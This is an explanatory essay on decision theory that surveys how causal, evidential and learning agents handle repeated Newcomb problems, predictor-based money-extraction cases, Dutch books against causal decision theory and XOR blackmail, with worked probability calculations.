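If the agent estimates the probabilities from past forecasts and says "zero" when they are tied, it will alternate between the two numbers, and the predictor will foresee each choice. After 20 rounds, the agent has lost 20 points. Its record shows ten forecasts of each number, about what it would expect if the predictor tossed a coin. Under its own causal graph, the chance of 20 straight losses was less than one in a million, but it considers no other graph that could explain them better. It may even accept that the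 predictor foresees everyone else's choices. Against a predictor that is right 99% of the time, it plays 100 rounds on average and loses 96 points, and against a perfect predictor it keeps losing indefinitely.

*Since when does CDT include backtracking on noticing other people's predictive inconsistency?*, a contribution to an online discussion, objects that thought experiments of this kind work only against an older version of CDT. In newer, deliberational versions, an agent treats its own leanings as evidence while deciding. Deliberating this way doesn't obviously help here. As the agent leans towards "zero", it starts to expect a forecast of "zero" and moves back towards "one", until it is evenly undecided. Each number then seems worth 1 point, so the agent still plays. Playing is the right choice if the agent picks its number by tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee, but otherwise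 it keeps losing.

### Letting the agent add arrows

Armstrong's 2020 proposal, *ACDT*, keeps CDT's rule for choosing but changes how the agent gets its graph. The name stands for "(a)causal decision theory", because the agent may add arrows that do not represent ordinary physical influences. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a causal graph and deletes every arrow into its decision, as CDT does. It keeps any information it has gained through those arrows.
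2. It considers adding arrows from its decision to any other variable, including earlier ones.
3. It checks the resulting graphs against its experience and keeps the one that predicts best.
4. It chooses the act with the highest expected value on that graph, treating the act as an intervention.

Armstrong does not say what an added arrow stands for. It could represent an influence on the past or the fact that somebody has modelled the agent. He concedes that adding arrows may seem gratuitous, but replies that deleting the arrows into the decision was gratuitous too. A CDT agent can reason about the effects of its acts but not about their causes, so the new arrows restore some of the information lost with the deleted ones, in a form the agent can use. He also suggests that we learned about causation from experience, and that we would think of it differently if we often met predictors.

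In "predictors exist", an ACDT agent soon learns that the forecasts track its acts. With a 99% accurate predictor, it then values another round at 0.01 × 3 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.96 points, so it leaves. In Newcomb's problem, after trying each act a few times, it finds that the graph with an arrow from act to forecast predicts better, so it takes one box. It also learns to cooperate with an identical copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma.

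### Comparing two graphs

Armstrong doesn't specify how the agent should compare graphs, but one way is to use Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent considers two graphs. On the first, the act doesn't affect the forecast, so the chance of a one-box forecast is the same for both acts. On the second, an arrow runs from act to forecast, so the chance may differ between the acts. The agent initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely for each of these chances and puts the odds against the arrow at 1,000 to 1.

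If the agent performs each act *k* times and the predictor is right every time, the record has probability (*k*!)² / (2*k* + 1)! on the first graph and 1 / (*k* + 1)² on the second. With two rounds of each act, these are 1/30 and 1/9, so the record is 3.3 times as probable on the second graph. The table shows how the agent's beliefs and choice change with more rounds.

| Rounds, half of each act | Evidence ratio in favour of the arrow | Probability of the arrow | Choice using only the more probable graph | Choice averaging over both graphs |
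|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.15% | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.33% | Two boxes | One box |
| 10 | 77 | 7.1% | Two boxes | One box |
| 16 | 2,701 | 73% | One box | One box |
| 20 | 32,065 | 97% | One box | One box |

With the usual payoffs, an agent that averages over the graphs switches to one-boxing while it still thinks the arrow is very unlikely, because it gains far more by one-boxing if the arrow exists than it loses if the arrow doesn't.

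These figures depend on the agent having varied its choices. If it had taken both boxes in every round and the predictor had always been right, the record would be equally probable under both graphs, however long it was.

### The missing common cause

The comparison leaves out the usual explanation of the predictor's success, a common cause of act and forecast. A graph with a common cause can fit any record of acts and forecasts as well as a graph with an arrow between them. Suppose the agent considered both graphs and initially thought a common cause 1,000 times as likely as an arrow. The probability of the arrow could then never exceed 1 in 1,001. That is just below 1 in 980, the point where CDT switches to one-boxing against a 99% accurate predictor, so the agent would take both boxes however many rounds it played.

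An ACDT agent cannot reach this conclusion, because its first step deletes the arrow from disposition to act, which the common-cause explanation needs. The agent can then explain the matches only with an arrow from act to forecast. It therefore takes one box partly because of how it models its own decisions, not only because of its data. Demski's implementability assumption has a similar effect.

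The same assumption could mislead the agent in everyday life. Suppose it tends to want ginger tea when it is about to get a cold, but doesn't notice any other early symptom. It will often get a cold after drinking tea. Because it has deleted the arrow into its decision, it may conclude that tea causes colds and give up something it enjoys. It could correct this mistake by flipping a coin to decide when to drink tea.

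What an ACDT agent learns in Newcomb's problem likewise depends on how it varies its act. If it deliberately takes one box in some rounds and both in others, the forecasts will match its acts whether the predictor reads its inclination or its policy, or foresees the act itself. If it chooses by flipping a fair coin, the forecasts will keep matching only if the predictor foresees how the coin lands. If the predictor reads the agent's inclination or policy instead, the agent will find no evidence for a causal arrow from its act to the forecast and will end up taking both boxes.

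Armstrong mentions a variation in which the agent adds arrows from its policy or program code instead of from its decision. If the predictor reads the policy, this gives the agent the correct graph. The policy comes before the forecast and influences it, so the new arrow represents an ordinary cause.

### Yesterday's act and today's forecast

Repeated play can also give an agent an ordinary causal reason to take one box, since a predictor that learns from the past may fill the box today because the agent one-boxed yesterday. Under Neal's conditions for Newcomb's problem proper, each agent plays only once, so this reason doesn't apply.

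If the predictor forecasts that the agent will repeat its last act, taking both boxes gains the agent $1,000 now and costs it $1,000,000 in the next round. A CDT agent with the correct causal graph therefore takes one box as long as it values a dollar in the next round at more than a thousandth of a dollar now. If it knows that this is the last round, it takes both.

This predictor could easily seem to foresee the agent's acts. If the agent changes its act only once in every 100 rounds, 99% of the forecasts will be correct. An agent that compares each forecast only with the act in the same round would put the causal arrow in the wrong place and miss out on $1,000 in the last round. To find the right arrow, the agent must switch acts often enough to distinguish the effects of its latest act from those of the previous one.

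### Other players' rounds and unseen outcomes

An agent that has never met the predictor may still have watched others play. Unlike some decision theories, ACDT does not assume that equivalent agents in equivalent situations get equivalent results. Its agent must first learn, from some experience of both its own results and other agents', that what happens to similar agents is evidence about its own causal graph. For example, suppose the agent has found in five other problems that the graph that fitted other players also fitted itself. If it initially treated every rate of agreement as equally likely, it should now assign a probability of 6/7 to agreement in the next problem. It can then use other players' records for a problem it has not faced.

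Sometimes an agent will not get a second try, so it has to learn from other agents or from less dangerous cases. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a selfish driver finds a traveller dying in the desert. The driver, who is very good at reading faces, will take the traveller to town only if he expects to receive $100 on arrival. Armstrong says an ACDT agent will learn that the offer depends on its later decision, and will pay. But an agent that tried to learn this by refusing to pay would die in the desert.

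Watching others doesn't help if nobody sees the outcome. Armstrong imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the money may go to a charity the player supports. The player never sees the money, and doesn't know whether the charity or the predictor exists. Graphs with and without the arrow predict the same observations, so playing more rounds can't show which is right. Armstrong thinks an ACDT agent could accept the arrow only by generalising from cases it had been able to check.

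In another of his examples, *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the player for $100. On heads it pays the player $10,000 only if the player would have paid on tails. A policy of paying earns $4,950 a round on average. But a player who has just seen tails gains nothing by paying in that round, and on heads the player has no decision to make. An ACDT agent that adds arrows only from its decision therefore refuses to pay. If it played often enough, it might notice that players who pay on tails get rewarded on heads, or it could add arrows from its policy instead.

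Armstrong admits that ACDT learns slowly, and suggests giving the agent better initial beliefs. For example, it could start with a high probability for the arrow whenever the evidence would convince a person that the predictor was accurate. The agent could then take one box the first time it played, but its designers would have supplied the conclusion it would otherwise have had to learn.

### Kosoy's argument

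The researcher Vanessa Kosoy thinks decision theorists are wrong to treat learning a model and choosing with it as separate problems. In the comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), she objects that theorists assume a particular kind of model, such as a causal graph, without asking how an agent would acquire it. In her view, a kind of model is meaningful only if there is a procedure for learning it.

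Her example is a reinforcement learner that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly. She says such a learner looks like a CDT agent because, in its model, its acts and observations influence later observations, while nothing causes the acts. Yet she expects any such learner to end up taking one box, because doing so brings in the money. In its learned model, taking one box causes the money to appear, so the relationships it learns need not be physical causes.

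Contributors to other online discussions also expect AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, to learn one-boxing in repeated play. AIXI considers every computable account of how its observations depend on its acts and gives simpler accounts more weight. It then chooses the act with the highest expected reward. It would need unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it. AIXI could find a simple account on which one-boxing puts money in the box, and it would then take one box. But it would have to try one-boxing first, and it explores only when it expects the information to increase its total reward. One contributor imagined several copies of AIXI, each connected to a robot arm. If the arms always moved in unison, each copy would conclude that it controlled all of them.

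Kosoy's claim about *any* reinforcement learner is too strong, because Bell and colleagues showed that a learner facing a predictor that reads its policy can settle on taking both boxes. Kosoy herself notes later in the discussion that a perfect predictor needs either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random numbers, and that an agent would find it hard to discover that a predictor was responding to its probabilities.

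Demski agreed with her that theorists shouldn't separate learning from deciding. Another commenter objected that using a model that separates them doesn't require believing that they are really separate. Similarly, formulas from calculus give the volume of a sphere whether or not space is infinitely divisible. This is a reasonable defence of causal graphs as a tool, but it doesn't explain where a particular graph comes from. That matters in Newcomb's problem because CDT's recommendation depends on a single arrow in the graph.

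Her argument leaves open the possibility that an agent could learn about *physical* causes. An agent that had also studied seals, clocks and cameras could learn that the contents of a box stay the same while someone decides what to choose. A learner that sees only acts and rewards has no such evidence, so it isn't surprising that the arrows in its causal model don't single out physical causes.

### Hypotheses about a predictor

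Kosoy helped develop *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory for agents whose world is too complicated for them to describe exactly. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of one, and the agent chooses the policy that does best under the worst distribution in the set. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she explained how such an agent could learn to one-box in repeated play without anyone giving it a causal graph.

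The agent can adopt a hypothesis under which the predictor may make any forecast, but a false forecast would bring the agent infinite utility. Experience never contradicts this hypothesis, because a perfect predictor never makes a false forecast. Because the agent plans for the worst case, and a false forecast is never the worst case, it acts as if every forecast will be right. It compares one-boxing with a full box against two-boxing with an empty one, and takes one box. Kosoy at first considered the infinite utility ad hoc, and later replaced it with a hypothesis under which a false forecast is impossible. Neither version fits a predictor that is right only 99% of the time, since the agent would eventually see a mistake.

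The method also requires the environment to satisfy *pseudo-causality*, which means that what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. If the predictor expects the agent to take both, it leaves that box empty, so the agent never sees it full and can fail to learn that leaving the $1,000 behind would have earned it more. If the predictor sometimes fills the box at random, the agent does sometimes see it full, and the method works again. Kosoy described a similar solution in which the agent adds random noise to its own actions, but she found it somewhat hacky.

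### A Newcomb test without learning

Aryal and colleagues implemented part of this theory in a working agent that compares policies. In their Newcomb test, the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box holds either $10 or nothing.

The agent takes one box with probability *p*, and the predictor reads *p* with accuracy α. It forecasts one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α), which is *p* for a perfect predictor and one-half for one that guesses. The policy's average winnings are

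10 × [*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − *p*).

Raising *p* increases the winnings if 10(2α − 1) is more than 1, that is, if α is above 0.55. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50. With a 90% accurate predictor, always taking one box earns $9 and always taking both earns $2. The agent's average results over 1,000 episodes agreed with this calculation.

The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this test shows that it can plan, but not that it can learn. A similar agent does learn in another experiment in their paper, but that experiment uses slot machines and has no predictor.

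An agent without this information could one-box every time for a while, then two-box every time, and compare how often the opaque box was full. This would teach it how the forecast depends on its policy, which is the information Aryal and colleagues supplied. With these payoffs, the agent should settle on one-boxing if the box was full more often under that policy by over 10 percentage points.

### Learning to predict oneself

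*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) presents a theory in which agents learn how other agents' behaviour depends on their own. AIXI and most reinforcement learners predict what they will observe after each act, but treat the act as coming from outside the model. The agents in this theory also predict their own acts. Each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so an agent's act can be evidence about what others do.

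The researchers give two reasons such evidence might exist. Agents may have a common origin, as two copies of one AI model do, or they may independently find the same solution to a problem. A method that favours simple hypotheses will tend to detect such similarities, because one program used twice takes less space to describe than two unrelated programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with a sufficiently general preference for simplicity always expects some dependence between its own policy and its environment. The agent then learns from experience how strong that dependence is.

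Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators each get 1, two defectors each get 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player loses 1. An agent gives probability *r* to the hypothesis that the other player always makes the same choice as the agent, and otherwise thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The expected value given cooperation is *r*, and the expected value given defection is 1 − *r*. As the agent sees more matching choices, *r* rises, and the agent starts to cooperate once *r* exceeds one-half.

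These agents learn correlations and reason as EDT recommends, with no causal arrow from one player's act to the other's. An agent's predictions become accurate with experience if its hypotheses include the true universe, even when the other agents are also learning. Meulemans and colleagues constructed an idealised agent that meets this condition, but like AIXI it is a mathematical standard that no one could run as a program. The theory shows that agents could learn the dependence between the players' acts without concluding that it is causal.

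### Is a learned arrow still causal?

An agent that has learned an arrow from act to forecast can take one box and still use CDT's formula, because the new arrow changes only the probabilities P(s | do(a)) used in the formula. Armstrong describes ACDT as essentially CDT with extra arrows. On this view, the agent that loses in "predictors exist" had a false causal graph, and correcting the graph didn't require a new decision rule.

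Spohn's causal defence of one-boxing, which models how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause its act, does not require backward causation. According to Neal, Spohn holds that the decision in Newcomb's problem precedes the forecast, even if the player first thinks about the question when the boxes are already full. On this view, thinking about it only reveals a view the player already held, so the decision can influence the forecast in the ordinary way. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. This is a strong objection if the player changes her mind after the forecast, though a predictor that is nearly always right must usually foresee such changes.

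Sjölander draws a similar causal arrow, from the player's decision theory to the forecast, but doesn't conclude that a CDT agent takes one box. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-box forecast when people follow CDT instead of EDT. A population of CDT agents ends up richer than one of EDT agents if Δ is less than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, which is 0.001 with the usual payoffs. If Δ is greater, the CDT agents end up poorer, but each still takes both boxes because the act itself doesn't affect the forecast.

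| | Where the arrow to the forecast starts | Does the cause come before the forecast? | What the CDT formula recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ACDT* | The act | No | One box |
| Spohn | The decision, made before the forecast | Yes | One box |
| Sjölander | The agent's decision theory | Yes | Two boxes |

Critics can reply that ACDT's arrow doesn't represent causation. Sjölander rules out causation because the forecast comes before the choice, and Nozick set aside influence on the past when he introduced the problem. Neal says Schmidt's supposed case of backward causation involves none in the ordinary sense. Kosoy agrees that what a learner finds in repeated play isn't physical causation, but she doesn't consider this a defect. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, keeps causal and non-causal connections separate. It adds non-causal knowledge to a causal graph and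 derives one-boxing from the combination.

The difference affects what else the agent should expect. If the act physically influenced the contents of the box, a shield around the box might block the influence, so it would make sense to look for one. If the match is due to a common cause or a copied program, no shield would matter. One worry in the discussion of Armstrong's proposal was that an agent that already understood ordinary causation would waste effort looking for the missing causal link. A reply was that the laws of physics already "predict" the agent along with everything else, so the agent could learn to see the predictor as a special case of this.

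A mathematical point also casts doubt on whether ACDT remains a causal theory. When no arrows lead into the decision, P(s | do(a)) equals P(s | a) for every state. If the agent then adds whatever arrows best fit its record, its causal values will equal the evidential values calculated from that record. ACDT can thus copy EDT by choosing its arrows freely, which resembles Vassend's complaint that evidentialists could copy CDT by choosing their conditional probabilities freely. Armstrong does expect ACDT and EDT to differ in a problem called XOR blackmail, where he thinks experience would teach an ACDT agent to leave out an arrow that EDT in effect assumes.

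An agent has better grounds for treating a learned arrow from its act to the forecast as causal if it chose its acts by flipping a coin while learning, since its own disposition then can't explain the dependence. On Price's account, a dependence that persists when acts are randomized this way counts as causal. Someone who insists that causes come before their effects will still deny that the dependence is causal, and will look for a common cause of the coin flip and the forecast.

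One commenter on Armstrong's proposal said he would find it easier to believe that a different decision theory was correct than that the causal structure was different. Given the same record, an agent could either keep CDT's formula and add the arrow, or keep the original graph and give up the formula. It would take one box in both cases.

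## Checking what was learned, and the options never tried

However the agent explains its record, it ends up with an expectation for each act. Under CDT, this is a *counterfactual expectation*, the value the agent thinks it would get by performing the act, even if it doesn't perform it. The agent can check its expectations for the acts it does perform, because it sees what follows. Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, turns this into a test: experience should not be able to correct a learner's counterfactual expectations systematically.

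A learner fails the test if its errors are systematic, meaning that in similar situations the act it performs repeatedly yields less than it expected, or repeatedly yields more. Someone who values a bet on a fair coin at half its prize is wrong on every toss but passes, because the errors cancel out.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other if they differ. In Demski's version, the opponent sees the learner's move before replying, so the learner always gets 0. Demski also assumes that the learner would have gotten 1 for the other move.

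A CDT learner doesn't know which move would win while it is deciding. If it thinks it will play heads with probability *p*, it values heads at 1 − *p* and tails at *p*. It therefore plays the move it thinks it is less likely to play, which keeps *p* near 1/2. The value it assigns to each move settles at 1/2, even though it never wins anything.

Demski then adds the option of not playing, for a certain 1/4. The CDT learner turns this down because 1/4 is less than 1/2. After 100 rounds it has nothing, though it expected about 50 and could have had 25. An EDT learner expects 0 from either move and takes the 1/4. (One sentence of the post has the EDT agent chasing the illusory 1/2, but the argument only works if this is the CDT agent.)

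As Demski tells it, the story is a weak objection to ordinary CDT. If an opponent sees a move before replying, the move causes the reply. A CDT agent that includes this arrow in its graph expects 0 from playing, so it declines. The case is harder for CDT if the opponent forecasts the move instead of seeing it, as in the game "predictors exist". The graph then has no arrow from move to forecast, so a learner that cannot randomise unpredictably still expects 1/2 from playing. If the forecast is right with probability *a*, playing earns 1 − *a* on average, so declining is better when *a* exceeds 3/4.

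Even then, causal theorists can take the 1/4. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that CDT recommends the gamble in cases like this only if the agent is risk-neutral. A risk-averse agent may prefer a certain 1/4 to what it considers an even chance of 1. But risk aversion changes only the agent's choice and leaves its mistaken expectation at 1/2. If the certain payment is small enough, an agent with ordinary risk aversion will play again and keep losing.

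*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) suggests what goes wrong. From bets in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes without knowing how often she has woken before, it concludes that CDT lets outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence its decision. One such outcome is winning at matching pennies against a perfect forecaster. A causal theorist will answer that supposing an act one won't perform always involves such outcomes, and that a decision theory has to compare them somehow.

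### Four conditions for agreement

A learner would pass Demski's test if its counterfactual expectation for each act equalled the act's conditional expectation, which EDT uses. Demski had already argued that the two expectations are equal under four conditions. His argument uses the two-step picture of choice described earlier, in which the agent settles on a policy, which then produces an act.

| Condition | What it contributes |
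|---|---|
| Compatible probabilities and causal structure | CDT and EDT work from the same causal graph, with probabilities that fit its arrows |
| Exploration | Every act has at least some small probability, so its conditional expectation is defined |
| Self-knowledge | The agent knows its policy when it compares acts, so the act reveals nothing more about what shaped the policy |
| Implementability | Only the policy influences which act occurs, so the act can't reveal an earlier factor in any other way |

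Suppose an agent knows that it will take one box with probability 0.6, and it then takes one box. If the forecast does not depend on the act, implementability means that the agent could learn about the forecast from the act only through its policy. It already knows its policy, so it learns nothing new. If the forecast still varies with the act, the graph must therefore contain an arrow from act to forecast. In both cases P(s | a) equals P(s | do(a)), so evidential and causal decision theory assign the same values.

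If the agent doesn't explore and is certain to take both boxes, EDT has to condition on one-boxing, an event with probability zero. An agent without self-knowledge learns about its policy from its act, so EDT again assigns $990,000 to one-boxing and $11,000 to two-boxing. Without implementability, a hidden factor could control both the draw and the forecast. The compatibility condition prevents a theorist from giving CDT a graph with act and forecast unconnected, giving EDT a table with a 99% correlation between them, and then blaming one of the theories for the result.

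The conditions make the theories agree, but which act they recommend depends on the predictor. Both recommend taking two boxes if the predictor reads the agent's policy. If it instead foresees the act drawn from that policy, both recommend taking one box, because implementability then requires a causal arrow from the act to the forecast.

Demski describes the argument as a version of the tickle defence, and it has the same weakness. He allows the agent's self-knowledge to be approximate, but with the usual payoffs it would have to be almost perfect. He also concedes that real agents may have causal beliefs that don't fit their other beliefs, and that these could be the cases where the theories differ.

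### A seller who can predict the buyer

In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer who gets $1,000 can say that the million was never available. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for a case without this excuse, where a CDT agent gives away money it could have kept.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer has no coin or other device whose result she can't predict. Whichever box he buys therefore contains $3 25% of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average (0.25 × $3 − $1).

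CDT still recommends buying. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to contain money. The buyer cannot change yesterday's prediction, so under CDT his expected gain from buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Once he has paid, he and the seller both think the box is probably empty.

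EDT recommends buying neither box, but a causal theorist can object to that too. If the buyer declines, the seller probably predicted it and filled both boxes. Each box is then at least 75% likely to hold $3, so the buyer passes up purchases that the causal theorist values at $1.25 or more. None of the three options is ratifiable, because whichever one the buyer settles on, another looks better.

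The seller needs very little skill. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A buyer who follows CDT then expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer think most people are predictable enough for this. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

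The buyer would earn 50 cents on average if he chose a box by tossing a coin whose result the seller couldn't predict. But standard CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin. It permits a toss only when the boxes seem equally good, and a buyer could break such a tie alphabetically instead. The seller could also watch for coin tosses and empty the boxes whenever she saw one. Tossing a coin would then *cause* a loss, so CDT would recommend against it.

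A second version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit in advance to refusing the boxes, and he knows he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy one. On Monday, he treats that purchase like any other event, so he expects to lose 25 cents on it and pays 20 cents to avoid it. He would have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

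A *Dutch book* is a series of deals that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Causal theorists already accept that an agent may want to commit to one-boxing before the prediction and yet take both boxes afterwards. The prediction comes between those two decisions and explains the change. Here, the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, and nothing relevant happens between then and Tuesday.

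Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider repairs to CDT. A buyer who evaluates a whole plan on Monday avoids the 20-cent fee, but a buyer with no Monday decision still buys a box. A more promising repair gives the buyer several probability distributions and has him judge each option by its expected value under the distribution that is worst for it. For each box, one of the distributions makes it probably empty, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is better by $1,000 under every distribution.

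### Betting on one's own expectations

*Dutch-Booking CDT*, a later post by Demski, exploits the gap between the two kinds of expectation more directly. A traveller in Death in Damascus is equally likely to choose either city, and CDT gives him a 50% chance of escaping Death. As part of the same choice, a bookmaker offers a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. CDT values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he accepts.

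Once the traveller has acted, but before he learns anything more, the bookmaker offers him 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. The traveller is now sure that Death is in the city he chose, so he expects never to pay the 3, and he accepts. If he survives, the two payments of 3 cancel out, so he loses 0.5 whether or not he survives. He could foresee this, but the bookmaker makes the second offer whether or not he takes the first bet, so the first bet still counts as a gain under CDT.

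Demski later revised the argument so that the agent buys a bet before deciding and sells it back while deciding. To apply this version to Newcomb's problem, suppose a CDT agent explores by one-boxing once in 1,000 rounds, and the predictor foresees even these choices 99% of the time. The opaque box is full in about 1.1% of all rounds, so one-boxing has a causal expectation of $10,980 but a conditional expectation of $990,000. A bookmaker sells the agent a contract that pays the agent's winnings minus $10,980, and applies only if the agent one-boxes. Before the decision, the contract is worth 0.001 × $979,020, or $979. While deciding, the agent uses causal expectations, so the contract seems worthless whichever act it considers, and it will sell the contract back for less than it paid.

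If the agent explored only once in a million rounds, the contract would be worth about 98 cents. If it never took one box, the contract would be worth nothing and the bookmaker could not exploit the agent. Demski accepts that the less probable an act is, the less a disagreement about its value can cost the agent.

A commenter on the first version doubted that it applied to every gap between the two expectations. In his example, an agent prefers the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray disrupted its workings. A bookmaker who wants to exploit the agent's beliefs about the right path has to make that path more attractive. But if it becomes the better choice, taking it is no longer a sign of a cosmic ray, and the gap disappears. Demski replied that the bets can be too small to affect the choice of path, though the loss is then tiny too.

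### What repeated losses can teach

Suppose someone buys 100 boxes from the seller and finds 75 of them empty. Under ACDT, which adds causal arrows to fit the record, he would draw an arrow from the purchase to the contents. He would then value another purchase at −25 cents and stop buying.

But the losses give him no reason to prefer that graph. He already believed that the seller was 75% accurate because she could detect his dispositions, and that common cause makes 75 empty boxes exactly as probable as an arrow would. On Monday, when he thought about Tuesday as an outsider would, he expected to lose 25 cents. His record contradicts only the 50-cent gain he calculated when choosing, and a causal theorist can deny that this calculation was a prediction. One commenter on Demski's argument took this view, saying that CDT is a rule for making decisions, not for forming beliefs.

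On this reading, the 50 cents is what a purchase would earn on average if something outside the agent chose it, so the right way to check the figure is to let a coin pick the box. If the seller can't foresee the coin, half the purchased boxes will be full and the average gain will be 50 cents, as CDT calculated. Demski's test compares the 50 cents with the results of deliberate purchases, to which that figure doesn't apply.

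This is a good defence of the 50-cent figure, but it doesn't justify using the figure on Tuesday, when the buyer has no coin and knows that his deliberate purchases lose money. He can stop buying without changing his causal graph if he concludes that the figure is a poor guide for someone as predictable as he is. He would then be giving up, at least here, the way CDT turns causal beliefs into choices.

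Schwarz tries to avoid this conclusion in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He prefers a version of CDT in which an act must have the highest expected utility given the agent's beliefs at the time of choice. As the buyer settles on box 1, he comes to expect it to be empty, so CDT no longer recommends buying it. The same happens with box 2. Declining isn't stable either, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the 20 cents.

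In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco uses the same feature of CDT to answer a different objection. As the traveller in Death in Damascus sets off for Aleppo, for example, he becomes surer that Death is there, although he has no new outside evidence. This suggests that the test should use the expectation an agent has when it acts. A buyer who has settled on box 1 expects to lose 25 cents, and his record matches that expectation.

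However, if the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision ends, Schwarz finds no stable choice for the buyer, who is left without the advice he needs. Schwarz thinks not buying is intuitively better, but he can also understand the view that rationality gives no guidance in such a case.

A case from Gallow, which Schwarz also discusses, is harder for this version of CDT because here the theory does recommend an option. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put $0 in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one and −$100 in the one before. If the agent will switch, its present box probably holds −$100 and the next one $0. If it will keep its box, that box probably holds $0 and the next one $100. The next box is $100 better either way, so CDT recommends paying the $60. Against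 a perfect predictor, an agent that follows this advice always ends up $60 poorer, while an EDT agent keeps its box and breaks even.

Schwarz replies that the predictor treats the two agents differently, as in Newcomb's problem, since the CDT agent's first box contains −$100 and the EDT agent's contains $0. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) describes a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse, as it did in Wells's case of the cheque and the light. We therefore can't rank the theories by losses alone, but Demski's narrower complaint is about an expectation that is repeatedly wrong in the same direction.

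### Feedback on only one act

CDT passes this test in an ordinary round of Newcomb's problem. An agent certain to take both boxes from a 99% accurate predictor expects $11,000, which is what two-boxers average. EDT gives the same figure for two-boxing. The theories differ on what one-boxing would have paid, which this agent never learns because it always takes both boxes.

Trying both acts may not settle the matter. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers a repeated Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the clear box, and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. He treats the learner's beliefs as prices in a market where bettors with different hypotheses compete. If the learner one-boxes with probability *p*, a bettor with the usual causal view values one-boxing at $10*p* and two-boxing at $(1 + 10*p*). A rival bettor values one-boxing at $10 and two-boxing at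 $1.

At *p* = 0.5, the causal bettor values one-boxing at 5 and two-boxing at 6. Suppose the learner takes one box and gets 10. The rival was right about one-boxing, but the market also needs a price for what two-boxing *would* have paid. The causal bettor now values it at 11, because the box turned out to be full. The rival still values it at 1, and no observation can show which of them is right. If the causal view dominated the market beforehand, the price stays near 11, and the rival probably loses what it staked on 1.

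The causal expectations fail Demski's test here, since one-boxing keeps paying 5 more than expected and two-boxing 5 less. Yet the causal bettor may keep its influence indefinitely despite these errors. The errors don't show up in the learner's overall average either, because both bettors expect the learner to earn 1 + 9*p* a round.

The result would change if the market cancelled and refunded all bets about an act the learner didn't perform, because the rival would then win money every time. Demski wants a rule with this effect, but that is a choice about how to learn and isn't determined by the record of play. A colleague of his once defended the causal learner's position. A learner that one-boxes only as an experiment might think that the predictor rewards experiments but would leave the box empty for anyone who one-boxed for the money, and more experiments can't refute that belief.

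### XOR blackmail

Demski calls the silence about acts that an agent never performs a "major caveat" to his argument, and illustrates it with XOR blackmail. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives an earlier version with full numbers. An agent has invested in a company whose chief executive may be involved in a scandal. It puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4% and would lose $150 million if there were one. A researcher who knows the truth about the scandal, and can predict the agent perfectly, sends a letter demanding $100 million in exactly two situations:

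- there is no scandal, and the researcher predicts that the agent will pay;
- there is a scandal, and the researcher predicts that the agent will refuse.

The letter explains all this but doesn't say which situation has arisen. CDT recommends refusing because paying can't prevent a scandal. EDT recommends paying because the agent loses $100 million given that it pays and $150 million given that it refuses.

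| | Agent that pays | Agent that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of receiving a letter | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Scandal when a letter comes | Never | Always |
| Overall chance of a scandal | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Average loss | $100.2 million | $0.6 million |

Someone who always pays expects no scandal after paying, and there never is one. Someone who knows he always refuses expects a scandal whenever he gets a letter, and he is right too. (Demski writes that both expect no disaster, which can't be true of a refuser holding a letter, but his point doesn't depend on it.) Neither ever sees what follows the act he doesn't choose, so experience will never make them agree, although one loses 167 times as much as the other.

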